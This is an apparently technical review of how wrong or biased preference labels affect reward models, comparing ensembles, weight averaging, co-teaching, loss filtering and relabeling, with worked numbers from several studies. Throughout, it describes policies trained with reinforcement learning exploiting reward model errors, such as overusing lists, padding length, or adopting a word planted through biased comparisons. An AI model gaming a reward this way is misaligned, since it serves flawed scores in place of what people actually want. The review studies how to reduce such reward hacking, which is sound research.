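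More generally, let p be the probability that a training run learns to use a feature. With averaged scores, the feature's expected effect is proportional to p. With averaged parameters, the same simplified network gives an expected effect of p² + p(1 − p)/M for M models, which approaches p² as M grows. The table compares a common pattern that 90% of runs learn with an unusual detail that 20% learn.

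| How the models are combined | Effect of the common pattern | Effect of the unusual detail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores, any number of models | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Averaged parameters, two models | 0.86 | 0.12 | about 7 |
| Averaged parameters, six models | 0.83 | 0.07 | about 12 |
| Averaged parameters, unlimited models | 0.81 | 0.04 | about 20 |

If this is right, two models achieve only part of the possible reduction, which fits the small effect in the experiment. The researchers didn't report how much six models memorized.

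The explanation also implies that weight averaging fails when every run memorizes a wrong label through the same detail, because p and p² are then both 1. This could easily happen with a short response that contains one very distinctive phrase. Averaging can also weaken correct but rare patterns, because a pattern that only 20% of runs learn fades as much as a memorized error does.

### Policies trained on weight-averaged scores

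The researchers then used the reward models in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and evaluated the results with a larger reward model and the language model that had labeled the data. With 25% of the labels swapped, weight averaging gave better results than the best single models or averaging the scores of two models, and averaging the weights of six models worked better than averaging those of two. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 responses, the six-model weight average improved on the best single model by up to about 0.35 points with correct labels and 0.6 points with some labels swapped. Scores ranged from roughly 3 to 7.

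In reinforcement learning, weight averaging raised peak quality and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With correct labels, averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate. The paper's best-known result, a 79.4% win rate over a policy trained with a single reward model, also comes from an experiment with correct labels.

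The only ensemble in these tests averaged the scores of two models, because larger ensembles would have required too much computation. *WARM* therefore doesn't show that weight averaging is better than a conservative ensemble of five models.

### Are the two findings compatible?

*WARM* concludes that averaging predictions doesn't make reward models more robust to wrong labels, while Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped most when labels were wrong. The two papers partly agree about averaging. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n test with flipped labels, averaging improved on single models but still led to overoptimization. More conservative ways of combining the predictions prevented it, but *WARM* did not test them.

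The papers also measured different things. *WARM* checked whether the models agreed with wrong labels on the training pairs, while Coste and colleagues measured the quality of new responses. Models that agree on a training pair can disagree on new responses if they fitted the label using different details. One may have memorized an odd phrase and another the way the response ends. A new response that contains only the phrase would get an inflated score from only the first model, so a conservative rule would reject it.

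Some evidence for such disagreement comes from Coste and colleagues, who measured how much the five models' scores varied on the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. The variance started much higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. Training on the mean then increased it by a factor of about 2.5, so the policy moved toward responses the models disagreed about. Training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%.

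One would expect this pattern if the models had memorized the same labels in different ways, but a weak signal could also produce it, because models that learn from less information vary more between seeds.

It is also unclear how often two models memorize the same wrong labels. Averaging scores didn't reduce agreement in *WARM*, but that is little evidence either way. Suppose each model's margins on the swapped pairs are normally distributed and 47% are positive, about the share in the experiment. If two models had memorized entirely unrelated labels, averaging their margins would still leave 46% positive.

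A direct test would measure how much the five models disagree on the flipped training pairs, on paraphrases of the responses those labels favor, and on similar responses to other prompts. An ensemble should help if the models agree on the training pairs but disagree on the paraphrases and similar responses, but not if all five also give those responses high scores.

### Does disagreement reveal wrong labels?

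Disagreement between models may not be a reliable warning sign. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reversed different shares of the labels in several preference datasets and measured how uncertain different reward models became. Disagreement within an ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter models did not track the share of reversed labels.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher variance in the earlier experiment, where the models were far smaller and the responses came from a policy under optimization. Disagreement among the models reflects what they could not learn from the data. With enough data, five models can all learn that people are split over a pair, and will then give it similar small margins.

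Sun and colleagues propose a single reward model that outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ for each response. Their measure of uncertainty is how much a response's distribution of possible scores overlaps with those of other responses, on average. For two responses with the same spread, the overlap is

overlap = exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²)).

This measure did change with the share of reversed labels. It rose until about half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one.

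The measure would rise even if the model learned nothing about which labels were wrong, because wrong labels shrink the gaps between scores, and smaller gaps mean more overlap. With σ = 1, two responses 4 points apart have an overlap of 0.14. In the earlier example with 20% flipped labels, the best-fitting margin was 1.39, which raises the overlap to 0.79. The experiment therefore shows that the model can detect noisy data overall, but not that it can identify a single response whose score comes from a memorized error.

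When most labels are reversed, the model also becomes confident in the wrong preference. It would presumably be just as confident about a bias that most labelers share. In reinforcement learning, subtracting the model's uncertainty from the score produced a better policy than any of the ensembles, but Sun and colleagues don't report adding wrong labels in that test.

### Giving each model different data

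The most obvious way to keep the members of an ensemble from having the same memorized errors is to divide the comparisons among them. Each model then memorizes only the errors in its own share of the data. If one of five models overrates a response by 3 points because of a wrong label, the ensemble's mean score rises by only 0.6 points, and the worst-case score usually doesn't rise.

Dividing the data among the models gives each one less to learn from. If five models share 46,000 comparisons, each gets 9,200. Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data for this reason, citing earlier work in which training on less data led to higher validation loss and worse performance. Khalaf and colleagues found that smaller datasets made reward hacking worse, so dividing the data could create more errors than it removes.

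Rare preferences would suffer most. If ten comparisons concern an obscure subject, each model gets about two of them, and some models may get none. A conservative rule then gives good answers on that subject low scores, because one model with too little data on the subject is enough to lower the score.

Training the models on partly overlapping datasets is a compromise. A worst-case rule works if at least one model didn't train on the wrong label and scores the response correctly. The table shows, for five models and 46,000 comparisons, how often at least one model would not have trained on a given wrong label.

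| Data for each model | Distinct comparisons per model | Chance that at least one model misses a given wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All the comparisons | 46,000 | 0% |
| A random 80% | 36,800 | 67% |
| 46,000 draws with replacement | about 29,100 | 90% |
| A random half | 23,000 | 97% |
| One of five separate parts | 9,200 | 100% |

Bagging, which draws each model's training comparisons with replacement, could help because nine out of ten wrong labels would be missing from the training data of at least one of the five models. Each model would still see 63% of the distinct comparisons. Correct labels are left out at the same rate, however, so a conservative rule would also discount preferences that depend on only one or two comparisons.

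No one seems to have compared these designs on flipped labels. Such a comparison would help show whether memorization is the main problem. If it is, five models trained on overlapping subsets of the data should protect a policy better than five trained on all of it, even though each model trained on a subset is slightly less accurate. If the main problem is a weak signal, the models trained on all the data should do better.

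*WARM* suggests another way to divide the data, which is to train each model on labels from a different group of labelers and then average the models' parameters. This could also reduce a bias that only one group has, but *WARM* doesn't test it.

### Errors that come from shared pretraining

Even models trained on separate comparisons can make the same mistakes if they start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by pretraining five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

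The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. When one model selected a response, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from other runs scored it noticeably lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons judged the summaries.

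In reinforcement learning, quality fell most often with single reward models, less often with ensembles from one pretraining run, and least often with ensembles from different runs. A separate language model that had not trained on the comparisons detected more reward hacking than the first judge, so judges that share training data with the reward models can miss some of it. Bai and colleagues' test with separate halves of the data probably also understated reward hacking, because its two reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data.

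Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the mean and more conservative rules, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior. This differs from the experiment with flipped labels, perhaps because their best-of-n tests stopped at 64 responses, too few to include rare errors often. They also didn't flip any labels, so their results concern ordinary human data.

Even when the reward models in an ensemble came from different pretraining runs, they shared some errors. About 8% of the assistant responses in the training data contained lists, with similar rates among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, lists appeared in about half of the policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the goal was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

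Isolated labeling errors probably don't explain such broad changes. The list example doesn't look like a simple labeling bias either, since labelers had not clearly favored lists. The reward models seem to have generalized to unfamiliar responses in the same wrong way. Agreement between models trained with different seeds is therefore weak evidence that they memorized the same label, because they can also make the same mistake where data are missing.

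Weight averaging works only if the models share a pretrained starting point, so it can't use the differences between pretraining runs that helped the ensembles most. It also produces only one score per response, so there is no disagreement between models to penalize.

### A bias that weight averaging preserves

*WARM* acknowledges that if every reward model relies on length, their average will too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested weight averaging against such a pattern. They trained a policy so that when a prompt contained "can you", its better answers tended to include "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

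The answers containing "AI" were better, so the labels were not wrong in the usual sense. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, and when two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the training comparisons, while only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. An ordinary reward model trained on these comparisons learned to reward the word as well as quality.

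The policy used the word in 19% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in every answer after training against a weight-averaged reward model. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking limited the rate to 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for weight averaging.

The simplified network predicts this outcome. Nearly every training run learns a pattern that appears in 41% of the comparisons, so p is close to 1 and averaging leaves the pattern intact.

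A much smaller share of such comparisons can be enough. Hahm and colleagues mixed them with ordinary HH-RLHF data and trained standard reward models on the mixture. When these comparisons made up 5% of the mixture, best-of-n increased the use of the word about as much as it had with the original dataset. By contrast, randomly flipping 10% of the labels barely reduced accuracy in Wu's experiment.

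## Co-teaching and other ways to filter or correct comparisons

Developers can try to find the wrong labels and drop them, reverse them or give them less weight, whereas ensembles and weight averaging leave them all in the training data. Most methods look for comparisons that a partly trained reward model ranks against the label, since networks tend to learn correct labels first. But reward models also get many correctly labeled comparisons wrong.

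### Selecting examples by their loss

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss in each batch. In the earlier example with 20% flipped labels, the best-fitting margin gives a correct label a loss of 0.22 and a flipped one 1.61, so dropping the 20% of examples with the highest loss would remove every error. In real comparisons, loss doesn't separate correct labels from wrong ones this cleanly.

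A filter that removes high-loss comparisons has to act before the model memorizes the wrong labels. This is easy in the first epoch, because each comparison's loss is computed before the model trains on it. From the second epoch on, a memorized wrong label can have a low loss and pass the filter.

A model that filters its own data tends to reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a reward model starts to favor long answers by accident. A correct label that favors a short answer then has a high loss, so the filter drops it, while a wrong label that favors a long answer has a low loss and stays. The next update strengthens the preference for length, which makes the next selection more biased.

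### How co-teaching works

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop by training two networks side by side. The networks have the same design but different random starting parameters. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every example.
2. Each network selects a set share of the batch, taking the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

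If one network wrongly keeps an example, the mistake goes to the other network, which may not share the bias that caused it. The share kept in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1),

where τ is the share the networks eventually drop and T_k is the epoch at which they reach it. Han and colleagues set τ to the true share of wrong labels and T_k to 10. With 45% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network keeps about 99 examples in epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 on. The networks can safely use nearly all the data at first because they have not yet started to memorize errors.

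The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. Symmetric errors change a label to any of the other classes with equal probability, while pair errors always change a given class to the same wrong class.

| Training method | 20% symmetric errors | 50% symmetric errors | 45% pair errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| One network filtering its own data | 80.8% | 71.1% | 58.1% |
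| Co-teaching | 82.3% | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Loss corrected for estimated error rates | 84.6% | 59.8% | 6.6% |

Exchanging examples helped most with pair errors, which are the easiest to mistake for a real pattern. When only 20% of labels were wrong, correcting the loss worked better than co-teaching. An older method that trained two networks only on examples they disagreed about reached only 48.8% accuracy with pair errors, so having two networks isn't enough by itself.

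The comparison understates how well ordinary training can do because it uses results from the final epochs. In the same experiments, the accuracy of ordinary training rose to a high level before falling, so early stopping would have narrowed the gap.

Results also depend on what share of the examples the networks drop. On handwritten digits with 45% pair errors, accuracy was 67% when that share was half the true error rate and 88% when it equaled the rate. Accuracy reached 98% at 1.25 times the rate, since digits are so repetitive that losing some correct labels does little harm, but it fell to 69% at 1.5 times.

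### Which comparisons have a high loss

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted co-teaching to reward models. They first tracked the loss on each HH-RLHF comparison over several epochs and defined three groups:

- robust pairs, the half with the lowest average loss,
- non-robust pairs, the half with the highest average loss, and
- ambiguous pairs, the half whose loss varied most between epochs.

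The ambiguous group overlaps with the other two. Some non-robust labels look like mistakes. In one example, a new cat owner asks what to buy, and the preferred reply is "What do you want to know?" rather than one that begins to give advice. One ambiguous pair contains two reasonable pizza recipes, but the preferred one opens by congratulating the user on an engagement.

The researchers trained one reward model on each group and another on the full dataset, then optimized a policy against each reward model. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses from supervised fine-tuning.

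| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Leaving out the half with the highest loss therefore produced a better policy than using twice as much data. But that half can't be mostly mistakes, because the policy trained from it still won more often than it lost on harmlessness.

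The ambiguous group may be the most relevant to memorization. If a model memorizes a wrong label, its loss on that pair might fall from 1.6 to 0.9 to 0.2 over three epochs, which is a large variation. A loss that stays high means the model has not memorized the label. The study didn't measure how many ambiguous pairs had losses that fell this way.

### Collaborative reward modeling

Collaborative reward modeling trains two reward models that exchange low-loss comparisons, as in co-teaching, but the share of each batch they keep stays fixed during training instead of falling. The method drops 20% of each batch when 0% or 20% of the labels are flipped, and 30% when 40% are flipped.

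At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts all comparisons by one model's margin, so that training runs from easy pairs to hard ones. This curriculum is meant to keep the two models at a similar level, so that each can evaluate the other's selections.

Most experiments used two 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained for two epochs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF, and the average over five tests that also cover training on the UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward datasets.

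| Flipped labels | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, collaborative | Five-test average, ordinary | Five-test average, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.53 | 77.63 | 72.56 | 76.88 |
| 20% | 65.78 | 76.19 | 67.82 | 74.23 |
| 40% | 64.42 | 74.36 | 62.83 | 68.23 |

The best-known result is a 9.94-point gain on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. The average gain at that level is 5.40 points, and the gain on HH-RLHF's own test set is only 1.13. The average is also uncertain, because the ordinary model's UltraFeedback scores at 40% flips are identical in every category to its HH-RLHF scores at 0%, which is probably a copying error.

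The reported RewardBench gain is too large to follow from the four category scores. With 40% of labels flipped, those scores average 67.3 for the ordinary model and 68.8 for the collaborative model. No weighting of the categories that gives the ordinary model its reported overall score of 64.42 can produce a gain of more than 7.2 points. At least one of the published numbers must therefore be wrong, unless the overall score includes something besides these categories.

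The gain on RewardBench was also larger with no flipped labels than with 40% of labels flipped. If the gain came mainly from removing wrong labels, we would expect the opposite, unless HH-RLHF already contains so many errors that the added ones hardly matter. Removing parts of the method gives some idea of where the gain comes from.

| Version | RewardBench, 0% flips | RewardBench, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
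| Ordinary training | 66.53 | 64.42 |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.24 | 67.56 |
| One model with the curriculum, no filtering | 73.72 | 71.50 |
| Two models exchanging pairs, no curriculum | 75.06 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 74.36 |

As in the image experiments, exchanging pairs worked better than self-filtering. But with 40% of labels flipped, sorting the data without dropping any pairs, even mislabeled ones, produced about 7 of the 10 points gained.

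This is hard to explain, because sorting should make the filter less effective. If the order were perfect, the last 40% of batches would contain only wrong labels, and the filter, which keeps 70% of each batch, would remove only 30% of them. With random batches, a perfect filter would remove three-quarters of the wrong labels. The models also have no useful margins to sort by at the start of the first epoch. Developers often lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so suspect pairs that come last would have less influence, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

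The gain comes from more than having two models. Without added flips, a plain ensemble of two separately trained reward models scored 68.79, while the two collaborative models scored 76.42 and 77.63 individually. The researchers didn't report the plain ensemble's score with flipped labels, which would be more informative about label errors. Two collaborative 3-billion-parameter Qwen models also beat a single 7-billion-parameter one, 77.22 to 72.96, with about 12% more training computation.

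### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer who knows the share of wrong labels, ε, can change the loss without deciding which labels are wrong. Two such corrections, called cDPO and rDPO, were designed for DPO but also work for reward models. If L(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary loss at margin m, they are

- cDPO: (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m), and
- rDPO: [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

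The cDPO loss limits how strongly a model fits any label. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so widening the margin on a memorized error past 1.39 raises the loss.

If each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected rDPO loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. On any one recorded label, however, the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of that label grows. At ε = 0.2, the size of its gradient with respect to the margin never drops below 0.33, whereas the ordinary loss's gradient approaches zero. A model with enough capacity to memorize individual labels can therefore keep lowering the rDPO loss by widening its margins on wrong labels.

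In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both corrections raised the five-test average from 67.82 to about 70 when 20% of the labels were flipped. At 40%, both did slightly worse than ordinary training. rDPO may have done worse partly because, at ε = 0.4, it gives its two loss terms weights of 3 and −2, which magnifies chance variation in the labels.

### Relabeling or softening suspect comparisons

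Both corrections assume the same error rate for every comparison. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024) instead adjusts each label separately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues train ten reward models on the same data in different orders and define a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the models. To check this measure, they had GPT-4 relabel the HH-RLHF validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% among pairs near zero and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest.

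A developer can reverse the labels of the pairs with the lowest preference strength, or replace every label with a probability, σ(preference strength). The pair in which the labeler preferred "That's a tough one" to advice on studying has a strength of −5.86. Its new label gives the preferred reply a 0.3% chance of being better, which nearly reverses the original label. The near tie about running routines has a strength of 0.0027 and gets a label of 50%.

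A reward model trained only on the weakest tenth of the data did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Reversing those labels made the group about as useful as normal data. With ordinary training on the whole dataset, accuracy peaked at around 4,500 updates and then fell. That peak was higher than the other methods' peaks on the original validation labels but not on the labels cleaned by GPT-4, so part of the apparent accuracy came from fitting label errors.

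Training each model on part of the data and letting it vote only on the rest would keep memorized labels from passing the vote. Iterative data smoothing also softens labels, but it uses a single model's predictions as that model trains.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use a different source of information before they let a model correct its own labels. Their reward model judges individual steps in mathematical reasoning instead of comparing responses. The usual automatic labels mark a step as correct if a language model can continue from it to the right answer, so they wrongly reward a faulty step that the language model later corrects.

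In the first stage, a second language model finds these self-corrections, and solutions that contain them are excluded from the labeling. In the second stage, a reward model trained on the improved labels replaces any remaining label that differs strongly from its prediction. Relabeling is safer after the first stage because a strong disagreement is then more likely to come from a wrong label than from a reward model error. The average F1 score, which reflects accuracy on both faulty and fault-free solutions, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

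*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses similar examples to identify reliable ratings of single responses. The method matches recorded ratings to the reward model's predictions. A match gets a larger penalty if the rated response is dissimilar to the one the prediction is for, or if the rating and prediction disagree. The method matches only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the ratings whose matches would have the largest penalties. In a small synthetic example, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong rating.

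For a response with no close neighbors, the best match is usually the prediction for that same response. The method then scores the match by the response's ordinary loss alone, so it works much like small-loss selection for unusual responses. Its theoretical guarantee covers only the examples it keeps, not the preferences it discards.

### Do policies exploit the filtered reward models less?

Better accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee less exploitation, because a few responses with wrongly high rewards barely affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that can detect exploitation, but they didn't run it on their own method. They used reinforcement learning to train policies against two reward models, one trained on clean labels and one trained with 30% of the labels flipped, and scored the policies with a separate gold-standard reward model. The gold score kept improving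 with the clean model. With the noisy model, it fell late in training and the policy moved further from the reference model.

A weak signal alone doesn't explain that decline, so the flips seem to have created errors that the policy exploited. Training a collaborative reward model on the same flipped labels would have shown whether filtering prevents this. For their own method, the researchers report only that GPT-4 judged the finished policies to be better in dialogue and summarization.

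Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whether policies exploit reward model errors by training policies without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence jumped and fluctuated late in training with the ordinary reward model, but rose steadily with reward models trained on reversed or softened labels. A sudden jump could mean the policy has found a narrow group of overrated responses, but the researchers didn't track true quality during training.

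When GPT-4-turbo compared the finished policies on harmful prompts, it preferred the one trained with softened labels in 69 of 100 cases and the standard policy in 7. On ordinary requests, the result was only 24 to 16. A method that widened margins without correcting any labels produced the same late jump in KL divergence but a much smaller gain on harmful prompts. Correcting the labels therefore seems to have helped, but either an improved reward signal or reduced exploitation could explain the better policies.

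In a small best-of-8 test on mathematics problems with known answers, a reward model trained on Xie and colleagues' original labels selected correct answers 71.5% of the time, slightly below the 72.7% from taking the policy's single most likely answer. Correcting the labels raised the figure to 75.9%. With only eight samples per problem, the test would usually miss rare errors in the reward model.

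Robot control provides the clearest evidence about true performance. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robot arms from comparisons of short clips of their behavior. It used three reward models. The first selected comparisons for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first, each keeping the 60% with the lowest loss.

With 40% of the labels flipped, a standard method failed completely at pressing a button, even though it also used an ensemble of three reward models. Having the models exchange comparisons raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. On a harder task with a hammer, exchanging comparisons also worked better than letting each model filter its own. Exchanging comparisons raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%.

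Even here, something other than reduced exploitation could explain the result. A robot can fail because its reward signal is too weak to teach the task, and Huang and colleagues don't report whether the learned reward kept rising as true performance fell. The system also collected new comparisons as the robot learned, so it had chances to correct false rewards that it wouldn't have had with a fixed preference dataset.

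### The cost to hard, rare and minority preferences

The main objection to all these filters is that a correct label can also have a high loss. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of 1,000 pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are right. The filters would flag the pairs where the model disagrees with the label.

| Wrong labels in the data | Wrong labels among the suspects | Correct labels among the suspects | Share of suspects that are wrong |
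|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 40% | 320 | 120 | 73% |

Filters therefore look much better in experiments where 40% of the labels are flipped than they would on data where several percent are outright mistakes. On such data, most of the comparisons they remove are correctly labeled, and these mainly express preferences that are hard for the model or rare in its training data.

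Zhang and colleagues' detailed results show some signs of this. With 40% of labels flipped, the collaborative method was less accurate than ordinary training on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category of deliberately difficult pairs. It scored 34.92% against 44.08% after training on HH-RLHF, and 54.17% against 58.96% after training on Skywork-Reward. With fewer flips, the two methods differed by less than two points on these datasets. The collaborative method also raised accuracy on reasoning from 72.49% to 86.15% after training on HH-RLHF with 40% flips.

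With UltraFeedback as training data, accuracy on safety fell from 68.71% to 56.29% even without added label flips. UltraFeedback mostly rewards helpful answers, so pairs labeled in favor of a refusal may have had a high loss and been filtered out, but the study doesn't check which pairs the filter removed.

Filtering also makes a reward model overconfident when people honestly disagree, because it removes the minority labels that show how small the true gap between two responses is.

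One reply to the objection is that two models are less likely to both discard a correct label than one model is to discard it. This helps when the mistake comes from one model's random initialization, but both models will have difficulty learning a preference that appears only a few times in the data.

Acting only on extreme cases works better. GPT-4 disagreed with nearly 84% of the labels on Wang and colleagues' 500 weakest pairs, a far higher rate than among all suspects in the 5% example. Some of GPT-4's agreement with the reward models could reflect shared biases. Developers can also soften suspect labels instead of dropping them, or have people review them. Human review costs more, but it can preserve a correct label on an obscure subject.

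Deciding how many comparisons to drop remains difficult. With 40% of labels flipped, the collaborative method scored 74.36 when it dropped 30% of each batch but 69.79 when it dropped 40%, the true share of added errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data, or about 8,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. That is enough to estimate precisely how often two judges disagree, but a developer who treated every disagreement as an error would discard far too many comparisons.

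### Errors that a filter keeps

Wrong labels on close pairs are hard to catch because their loss stays near 0.69, about the same as for a correct label. In Wu's experiment, errors on pairs with small margins did more damage than errors on clear ones, so a filter may miss some of the most harmful mistakes.

Filters can worsen a bias that labelers share. In the earlier example, where labelers chose a longer, more polished but worse response 70% of the time, the correct labels end up with a loss of 1.20 and the wrong ones with 0.36. If a filter drops the 30% of these comparisons with the highest loss, it removes every correct label and keeps every wrong one. Having two models exchange comparisons, as in co-teaching, doesn't help because both have learned the same bias.

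The robot experiments also reached this limit when Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, supplied the labels. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, but Huang and colleagues' full method, which includes a demonstration, still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both their method and the baseline performed poorly.
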